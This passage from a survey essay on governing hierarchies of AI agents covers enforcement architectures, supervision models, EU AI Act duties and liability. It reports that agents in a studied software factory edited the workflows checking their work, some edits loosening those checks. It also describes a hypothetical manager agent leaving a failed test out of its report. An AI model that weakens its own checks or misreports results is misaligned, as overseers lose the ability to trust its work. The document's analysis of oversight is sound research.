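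These controls all depend on support from the runtime. It has to be able to freeze an agent's work and resume it later, and to accept a substitute for an action. A rollback requires a saved copy of the earlier state and, for every outside effect, another action that reverses it. Tallam acknowledges that most current runtimes are furthest from the design on rollback, and that they offer the least access at plan formation, the most powerful of the seven points. Some agents never write down a plan that anyone could check.

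If the runtime doesn't cooperate, the company can still enforce rules where the agent interacts with an outside system, mainly when it retrieves data or commits an action. The result is close to Faramesh with an added check on data retrieval. Tallam's claim that the reasoning plane is present at every observable point therefore depends on the runtime's cooperation, which the architecture can't guarantee by itself.

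Tallam built and tested only the core of the policy engine. It made each decision in less than ten microseconds and narrowed permissions correctly in every trial. The full architecture has not yet been tested with live agents.

### Central and federated supervision

Someone has to write the rules that an enforcement point applies and deal with exceptions. Under central control, one office or top-level component does this for the whole hierarchy. *Framework for Governed Orchestration and Adaptive Lifecycle Management* (S R, 2025) describes a central design. A "primary orchestrator node" divides the work, another component selects the agents, and the agents work in isolated environments. A further module combines their results, and a "causal traceability ledger" keeps the history for auditors.

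Such a ledger would have to record orders as well as causes, since Mishra and Sharad showed that causes alone don't identify the order behind an action. S R's framework is a technical disclosure (a published description of an invention), so it belongs with the designs on paper.

Central control gives a company one set of rules and one view of all its lines, but it sends every exception to the same few people. In the *federated supervision* that Telukunta and colleagues propose as part of CASE, each team fully supervises its own agents within limits that the company sets. One person might be responsible for manager 1's four lines and be able to review, stop and correct their work, while the company sets the budget and the banned actions. The most serious alarms go straight to the responsible executive, so that nobody in between can play them down.

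The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organizations. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a condition for deploying agents:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here V(agents) is the peak variety of agent behavior, V(human) is the variety that people can handle unaided, and G is the gain from aids such as automatic sorting and summaries. If the agents produce 240 kinds of situation and the supervisors can handle 20, G must be at least 12. If doubling the number of agents quadrupled the variety, G would have to rise to 48. A company that can't reach the required gain should not deploy the agents.

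This is a good reason to fund oversight together with new agents, but it's a poor measure. Telukunta and colleagues admit that the behavioral quantities are hard to estimate. A summary also counts toward G because it saves reading, even if it leaves out the failed refund test. A gain of 12 could therefore mean that people understand twelve times as much of the agents' work, or that they no longer see most of that work.

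They also express the law in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

O stands for the oversight system and A for the agents' behavior. This version can't work as a test because it is always true, even for a supervisor who ignores the agents. Its right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which can never exceed H(O).

Federated supervision is weakest between teams. The company's twelve lines form 66 pairs, of which only 18 share a manager. No single team sees both sides of the other 48. CASE therefore adds a company-wide registry in which every workflow declares the files, tools and memory it shares with others. Any undeclared connection blocks deployment.

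CASE also divides agents into isolated groups to keep errors from spreading. The target is for each error to cause fewer than one further error on average. If that average, *k*, stays constant, an error leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) errors, including the first, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

These controls seem to be rare. None of the 22 tools fully covered interactions among agents, and only three partly covered them. Telukunta and colleagues also found no evidence of such controls in 35 publicly described deployments. They counted missing documentation as missing capability, so some companies may have controls they haven't publicly documented. The surveys are still fair evidence of a gap. We don't know whether CASE would close it, because the evidence for CASE comes from the experience of people who run large agent platforms,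 not from a controlled test.

Another proposal for large companies assigns the coordinating role to software. It has three rings: existing business systems, a *federation layer* of rule-based agents, and language-model agents. The federation layer coordinates the work and enforces permissions. It is predictable, which makes its decisions easier to trace, but it can only enforce what someone has written as a rule. The proposal's advocates cite a decade of deployments, but for most of that time companies had no language-model agents to govern.

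### Agents that write their own rules

Federated supervision still needs a company that can set limits for everyone. AgentCity is designed for agents with different owners, where nobody has that authority. Ruan and Zhang divide power so that agents legislate, software executes, and humans adjudicate.

The laws are *smart contracts*, publicly readable programs that run on a blockchain. To pass one, at least five agents must sponsor a proposal that divides a job into tasks. The agents debate the proposal and rank the alternatives, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. Software then checks the result against the constitution, and one of the system's own agents uses the result to fill in a standard contract. A final check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

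The rules have three levels. Humans write the top two, which are the constitution and the procedures for passing laws, doing the work and settling disputes. Agents write only the contracts at the lowest level. They can decide on tasks, budgets and deadlines, but they can't change how the system scores their own reliability. A human panel can freeze an agent or impose a penalty, which falls on the agent's owner.

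The hypothetical company owns all its agents and doesn't need them to vote. It could still copy the boundary between the rules that agents may set and the rules by which others judge them. For example, it might let manager 1 choose deadlines for its lines but not let it change what counts as a passed test.

The separation fails if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. The agents then pass harmful laws, the software carries them out, and nobody intervenes. Ruan and Zhang also assume the system's own agents are trustworthy, including the one that fills in the contracts, so their analysis doesn't cover faults in those agents.

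A planned experiment would run 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, for 200 rounds under four kinds of governance. The full system is predicted to complete at least eight of ten milestones, and agents without governance fewer than four. The main language model has not yet been selected, and much of the testing is deferred to a companion paper.

### A factory without an orchestrator

Jiang and Lysenko question whether routine software work needs an orchestrator. They studied a factory of about 30 agents that maintains a tool for applying security patches. Each agent starts on a schedule, reads the issues and proposed changes on GitHub, does one limited task and stops. No agent hands out work, and the agents coordinate through what others have left on GitHub.

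The factory's merged changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 as the agents came into use, but the agents' instructions kept changing, so the comparison can't show what caused the increase. Over the 15 days of the study, the factory fixed 450 of 704 reported issues. Agents had filed 95% of those issues, which makes the number of fixes a doubtful measure of progress.

The agents also changed the software that checked their work. They wrote 40 of 58 changes to the checking workflows, and two AI raters judged that seven of the agents' changes loosened the checks. In one case, agents sped up the process by running the slowest tests at night, which meant some failures would appear only after the code had been merged. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate gaming, and people reviewed these changes. However, one reviewer approved 502 of the factory's changes without asking for a correction,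 so it's unclear how effective that review was.

At least 25 of the 450 fixes were wrong. Reports, mostly from agents assigned to look for bugs, identified 22 of these within a day of the merge. The delay before each release left time to correct 14, but seven shipped uncorrected. The study didn't test whether the loosened checks had let them through.

This result is compatible with Cursor's experience, in which agents without planners avoided the hard parts of a large project. The factory's tasks each fit into one proposed change, and Jiang and Lysenko accept that closely connected work may need planners. Their setup for new factories, which they haven't yet tested, includes a manager agent that assigns tasks through the shared site.

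As the factory shows, a system without an orchestrator still needs controls that agents can't edit. Jiang and Lysenko plan to run hidden tests before each merge, outside the workflows that agents can change. To tell whether the tests halve the rate of wrong fixes, they would need more than 800 fixes in each group, or about three months of work.

### Two managers change the same template

Suppose the calculation line under manager 1 adds a row for the new tax to the company's invoice template. On the same morning, a reporting line under manager 3 rearranges the totals in that template. Both agents have permission, and each edit passes its own line's tests, but together the edits make the invoice show the tax twice.

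The table shows how each design could respond if the company had installed it fully.

| Design | Who or what notices | What can stop the second edit | Record that remains | State of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program agent alone | the program agent, if both managers report their plans first | an order to wait | two delegation records | similar planners in use for coding |
| Faramesh (Fatmi) | the authorization service, if a rule covers the template's version | a denied permit | two decisions, each with the rules and state behind it | prototype on one computer |
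| Five-Plane (Tallam) | the reasoning plane, if it sees both plans | a deferral until the first edit is finished | one evidence record per edit | core of the policy engine tested |
| CASE (Telukunta and colleagues) | the registry, which lists the template as shared | an automatic breaker or a person with override rights | registry entry and signed decisions | controls used in practice, no controlled test |
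| AgentCity (Ruan and Zhang) | an anomaly detector or the human panel | a freeze | task contracts and hashes of the work on a blockchain | experiment planned |
| Instant software factory (Jiang and Lysenko) | automatic tests or a human reviewer | a rejected merge | proposed changes, test results and reviews | one such factory studied for 15 days |

Faramesh would probably let both edits through under its basic rules, because it prevents duplicates only when two requests are identical, and these differ. The company would need a rule that an agent may edit only the version it has read. The check and the edit would also have to happen in a single step, as with reservations from a shared budget. Faramesh's permits specify the state they were based on, which would help if the tool rechecks that state as it writes. If the two lines had requested the same edit, the service would have carried it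 out once and given both the same answer, so an auditor could see why both claim the change.

In the Five-Plane design, if the first edit turns out to be wrong after the second has gone through, restoring the earlier template would also erase the second line's work. Tallam points to established methods for detecting such conflicts in databases but doesn't specify how agents would use them.

CASE could warn the company before either line started work, because both would have declared the template as shared. The registry doesn't show that this morning's edits clash, and neither team's supervision covers the other manager's line. An ordinary edit might not set off AgentCity's anomaly detector.

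The factory relies on common software practice. If both agents changed the same lines of the template, the repository would report a conflict and refuse to combine them automatically. If they changed different lines, only a test of the combined invoice or an attentive reviewer would find the doubled tax. Jiang and Lysenko's factory also has a queue that checks changes just before they merge, and it rejected 29 failing changes by agents. A queue like this could catch the doubled tax if it tests the two edits together and somebody has written a test for how often the tax appears.

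None of these mechanisms can determine which layout the company wants. Manager 1 and manager 3 each followed their orders, so the program agent or the head of product should decide. A repository can hold the second edit until one of them does. This is a good reason to combine a simple control at the bottom layer with authority above both managers.

### The cost of control

The checks are fast. At Fatmi's median of 2.24 milliseconds per check, authorizing all 2,400 calls in the tax job would take about five seconds. The merge queue in Jiang and Lysenko's factory delayed changes by a median of 26 minutes. That delay matters more, but it is still short compared with the median of 46 hours from report to fix. On one sampled day, the factory's agents cost $17 per merged change, excluding the cost of running the tests.

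Controls can require more code than the product itself. In the accessibility project that Davis and colleagues studied, the agents produced 420,000 lines of production code and 1.16 million lines of supporting tests, checks, documentation and tools, 2.75 times as much.

| Support code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Tests and other checks that run the software | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
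| Checks that read the code without running it | 238,000 |
| Other tooling | 162,000 |
| Infrastructure for agents | 110,000 |

Not all of this was needed to govern the agents, since an ordinary project also needs tests and documentation. Excluding those leaves 510,000 lines, still more than the product itself. The largest group of safeguards dealt with failures between the orchestrator and the agents below it. The professor kept adding mechanisms for those failures until there were 14.

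The number of lines of code is a poor guide to the project's cost because agents wrote them cheaply. The project cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the professor's salary, about $4,000 was subscriptions to the coding agents and other model use, and $6,000 was cloud hosting. The professor read almost none of the code and instead worked on the goals and the design, and decided which failures deserved a permanent control. A company budgeting for controls should therefore expect to pay mostly for experienced people's time, at least while building them.

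The study covers one project by one expert, who was also an author and chose which events to record. There was no second project with fewer controls, so nobody can tell how much of the support code was necessary. Davis and colleagues also don't report the long-term cost of maintaining that code.

Some controls replaced more expensive ones. At first, the professor had a crew of agents audit the code for violations of the system's design. As the code grew, a full audit no longer fit in an agent's context. The audits were expensive, their results varied from run to run, and violations still built up. The professor then described the system's components and their boundaries in a machine-readable form and replaced the crew, one part of the system at a time, with ordinary programs that check the same rules.

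## Who answers for what the hierarchy does

Some harmful actions will get past even well-placed controls, and somebody then has to answer for them. *Attribution* means establishing which agent acted. *Responsibility* belongs to whoever should have prevented the harm. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for the harm or accept punishment. Good records can settle attribution, but responsibility depends on people's roles, and liability depends on laws and contracts.

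### One overcharge, three questions

Suppose the invented company releases its tax calculation with the refund error, and 400 customers each pay $50 too much. The company's records are complete and accurate. The attribution tuple for the faulty edit lists task agent 7 as planner and executor. The trace contains the failed refund test, and the trace tree shows that manager 1 received a report of the failure but didn't mention it in its own report. The head of product approved the release after reading a summary that didn't mention refunds.

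The trace shows which agents did what, but several people could have prevented the harm. The head of product could have asked for the test results. The engineer who set up the managers could have had software attach failed tests to every report, and whoever runs the release server could have made it reject code that fails a test. The trace records only actions, so to find out whose job that was, the company has to look at job descriptions, instructions and the time each person had. It may find a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody had both the authority to stop the release and the capacity to understand it.

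The customers don't have to wait for that inquiry. Their contracts are with the company, so the company very probably owes them $20,000, whichever agent or employee made the mistake. Whether the company can recover any of this from the supplier of its AI model depends on its contract with that supplier.

The company can't pass its liability to its agents. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which cites the case, uses the term "legal attribution gap" for a related problem. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. In the terms used here, the gap concerns liability more than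 attribution.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between *providers*, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and *deployers*, which use it. A company that builds a hierarchy for its own use is both. Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in education, employment or the courts. Invoicing software is unlikely to count, but if the company also had one of manager 3's lines rank job applicants, that would be a high-risk use.

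Five articles of the AI Act matter most for that line. The European Commission publishes *Article 12*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 72* on its AI Act website, and the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces *Article 19*.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | provider | design it so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
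| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | provider | collect and analyze data on how it performs after sale |

Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For the recruitment line, the article doesn't expressly require a log entry to name the order behind an action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a legal interpretation,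 not a ruling, but it supports keeping delegation records even where the article doesn't mention them.

The retention period can also be too short. If a company rejects an applicant in January and keeps its logs for only six months, it will have no logs of the decision to examine when the applicant complains in September. Both retention articles also require a period that suits the system's purpose, so a company that expects late complaints should keep its logs longer.

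Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and stop it in a safe state. In a hierarchy, stopping manager 3 isn't enough if its twenty task agents carry on with their last orders. Under Article 26, overseers also need competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think the line endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the line and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. A company could assign a well-trained reviewer far more cases than anyone could understand, and a dispute would then be about whether people could "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14 requires.

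Article 72 is the only one of the five that mentions interaction between AI systems. It requires the provider to include that interaction in its monitoring after sale, "where relevant". *Recital 155*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to interaction with other devices and software. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

### When the duties apply

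Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

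This postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so Article 72 will probably have little practical effect until they apply.

Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the company starts its recruitment line in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the line may never come under these duties. But many hierarchies change all the time as people rewrite instructions and replace models, and the company would have to decide which changes are significant.

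### One system or 64 agents

The AI Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. According to the Commission's answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are more useful for a hierarchy. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a company must assess several AI systems as a whole if they serve a combined purpose or together materially influence a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate their actions, so a company can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting the work among them. Only a separable component that does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk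 purpose, can stay outside the category.

In the recruitment line, one agent might extract each applicant's qualifications, another score them and a third rank the scores. The company couldn't argue that each step is harmless by itself. An agent that only converts the applications to one file format might fall outside the high-risk system. Manager 3 is part of that system if it chooses the criteria, and so is the program agent if its goals influence the ranking. Manager 1 and its tax lines have no part in choosing applicants, so they should fall outside it. On this reading, the duties apply to the group of agents that shapes the decision, which may include several agents but not all 64.

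Drawing that boundary requires knowing what each agent can affect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore argues that a provider should start by listing all of its agents' external actions, data flows and connected systems, rather than by classifying their architecture. It concludes that a high-risk system whose behavior drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. In the software factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied, agents wrote most of the changes to the workflows that checked their own work. Such drift might begin this way, though in this case it was traceable because the changes were on record.

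*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human participant has a distinct role. A hierarchy that starts new agents as it works strains all three assumptions. The draft guidelines partly address the problem of unclear limits by considering the agents' combined purpose, but they don't specify who should act when the system's risks change after deployment.

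### When another company runs a layer

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none can control the others' agents by itself. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The report warns that the available controls, and who can use them, differ across these tiers. The company's own 64 agents are under singular governance, but when the translation firm's agents join the work, the company can no longer stop every agent in the chain.

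The same happens if an outside firm hosts the agent that scores applicants. The company's logs contain the request and the score, but not how the agent arrived at the score. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only if the logs are under their control. If the firm counts only as a component supplier, neither article requires it to keep any logs, so both companies could comply even if nobody can explain the score.

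Article 25 of the Act addresses this through contracts, by requiring a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that duties to disclose information can solve what they call the many-hands problem, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that responsibility for it is fragmented. Agents widen the gap between what the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer each know. A contractual right to the firm's logs won't help the company explain an outcome if the logs don't contain the explanation.

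The 2026 Singapore Consensus proposes the simpler rule that whoever operates the orchestration layer should maintain oversight along the whole chain. This gives an injured customer or a regulator one place to start, and the orchestrating company is usually the only one that knows the full set of orders. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, likewise argue that oversight should shift toward the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. Their proposal is compatible with Fatmi's objection to relying on orchestrators for authorization, because a company can answer for the layer without letting the layer's model approve its own plans.

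An orchestrating company may have to answer for work it can't see. The invoicing company can stop sending orders to the scoring firm, but it can't inspect the firm's agents without permission. If the firm has its own manager agent and passes some of the scoring to a third company, there are two orchestration layers, and the rule needs a further agreement about where one company's oversight ends. The Consensus is also a statement by researchers, not a law, so ignoring it doesn't by itself make a company liable.

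Governments have started to publish guidance specific to agents. Besides the Australian work, Singapore has a 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, which Mila's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites.

### A named person for every agent

One position is that every agent should have a named person who answers for it. One reason comes from Surapani and colleagues, who hold that a consequential action should be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. A rejected applicant, for example, can challenge a ranking more easily if somebody is responsible for answering the complaint.

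The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organizational chart as proof of oversight. In its view, real evidence identifies not only the reviewer but also the decisions that person may make, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

But naming someone doesn't give them time to understand the work. One person would need about 44 hours to review the company's weekly tasks carefully. Three people, one for each manager, would need roughly 14.5 hours each, which is possible alongside other duties. If the number of tasks grew tenfold, three people couldn't review them all however they divided the work, and the named person would mainly be there to take the blame.

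In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can review each action without defeating the purpose of using agents. They propose that the person overseeing the agents instead set a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before the agents start. The agents work within this agenda, and afterwards the person inspects the logs and improves it for the next round. Because this person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, they owe an account of what happened even if they were not at fault. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*.

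This is why the head of product must still answer the question about refunds, even though nobody could read 2,400 tool calls. The head of product could have required a refund test before the work began. But answerability in this sense is moral, so it doesn't by itself establish that the head of product should pay or lose their job. It also makes people answer for bad luck when a sensible agenda fails, and a detailed agenda can give its author an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues discuss both objections. The illusion is the greater danger in a hierarchy, because the program agent may reword the agenda before any task agent receives it.

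### An owner for each line or system

Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy, giving people ownership of batches or whole systems, requires less reading. Ownership suits repeated work, where an owner can learn from the pattern of errors and has the authority to change the process that produced them.

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which could help such an owner find out what went wrong. If the owner never required refunds to work, the refund error was a failure of specification. If the owner did require it but the engineer left the requirement out of the agents' setup, it was a failure of translation. It would be a failure of compliance if a manager agent ignored an instruction to report failed tests, and a failure of inspection if the agent reported them but nobody opened the report. Most of these failures lead back to a person.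 Even if the manager agent disobeyed, there is still the question of why the company relied on an instruction when it could have used a control that the agent couldn't bypass.

Ownership works less well when harm arises from interactions between lines. When the calculation and reporting lines changed the same invoice template and the tax appeared twice, both owners could show that their own edit had passed its tests. The company could appoint a third owner to answer for interactions across all twelve lines, but that person would be responsible for the part of the system that is hardest to understand, and could easily have authority over it without enough capacity to oversee it. Alternatively, each owner could answer for every effect of their line, including effects that depend on another line's work. This would give owners a reason to coordinate, but it would also make them answer for changes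 they couldn't have known about.

### Liability for the organization that deploys the agents

The simplest arrangement for the overcharged customers is for the company to pay. It chose to use the agents, profits from them, and holds the records. A customer who had to prove which agent or employee was careless would need access to those records and the skill to read them.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't escape liability by calling its agents unpredictable. In many legal systems, negligence depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make that kind of harm foreseeable, so the unpredictability is part of the risk the company took on. *Strict liability* would go further, making the company pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues call it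 an open question whether the law should impose strict liability on deployers, including whoever is responsible for an orchestrator that directs many other agents.

The main argument against strict liability for deployers is that they may have to pay for faults they can't fix. If only the scoring model's developer could have detected its bias, making the invoicing company pay does little to improve the model. Blycha and colleagues add that companies may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage the liability or insure against it. These objections support letting the deployer recover money from its suppliers, but they only weakly support leaving the customer uncompensated. Compensating the customer also doesn't identify what went wrong, so the company would still need someone responsible for changing the process.

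Courts are also considering claims against suppliers. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The *Mobley* ruling did not decide the claim and the California case has just begun, so neither establishes how courts will divide losses along a chain of agents.

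### Legal limits built into the infrastructure

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would settle who is liable before an agent acts. An independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organization. Each system would carry "smart legal instruments", which are contracts and other legal terms in a form that software can evaluate. The software would check each action against these terms before the agent took it, and a clause could bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Revoking the registration would work as a legal kill switch by ending the agent's authority.

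Like Faramesh, AULA checks each action before it runs, but it also checks whose legal authority the action rests on. This would be most useful between companies. When the translation firm's agent accepted an order, both companies would know who answers for it and under which contract, without having to reconstruct this after something went wrong. Besides harm, the architecture covers rights, such as who owns the data or text that an agent produces.

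AULA would do less about errors like the one with refunds. Task agent 7 had permission to edit the tax calculation, and its edit broke no term that software could check without knowing the correct tax. A clause requiring correct invoices would work only if someone had also supplied a test for them. AULA would establish that the company answers for the edit, which was already clear, but not which person should have prevented it.

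AULA also depends on other companies joining. An unregistered agent has no legal instrument for others to check, and a company that refused to deal with such agents might lose customers and suppliers. Blycha and colleagues want governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They predict that without such constraints, agents will probably cause broad economic instability. But they still list empirical validation of their architecture as an open question, along with a formal specification and an account of how attackers might defeat it. They also list poor drafting, liability outside the framework and participants who never join it as limits.

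The invoicing company and its partners could adopt part of the idea without a registry. Their contracts could name the organization that answers for each agent, require both sides to keep delegation records for the same period, and state who pays the customer first and who reimburses whom. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a customer could still sue any of them, and a court could divide the loss differently.
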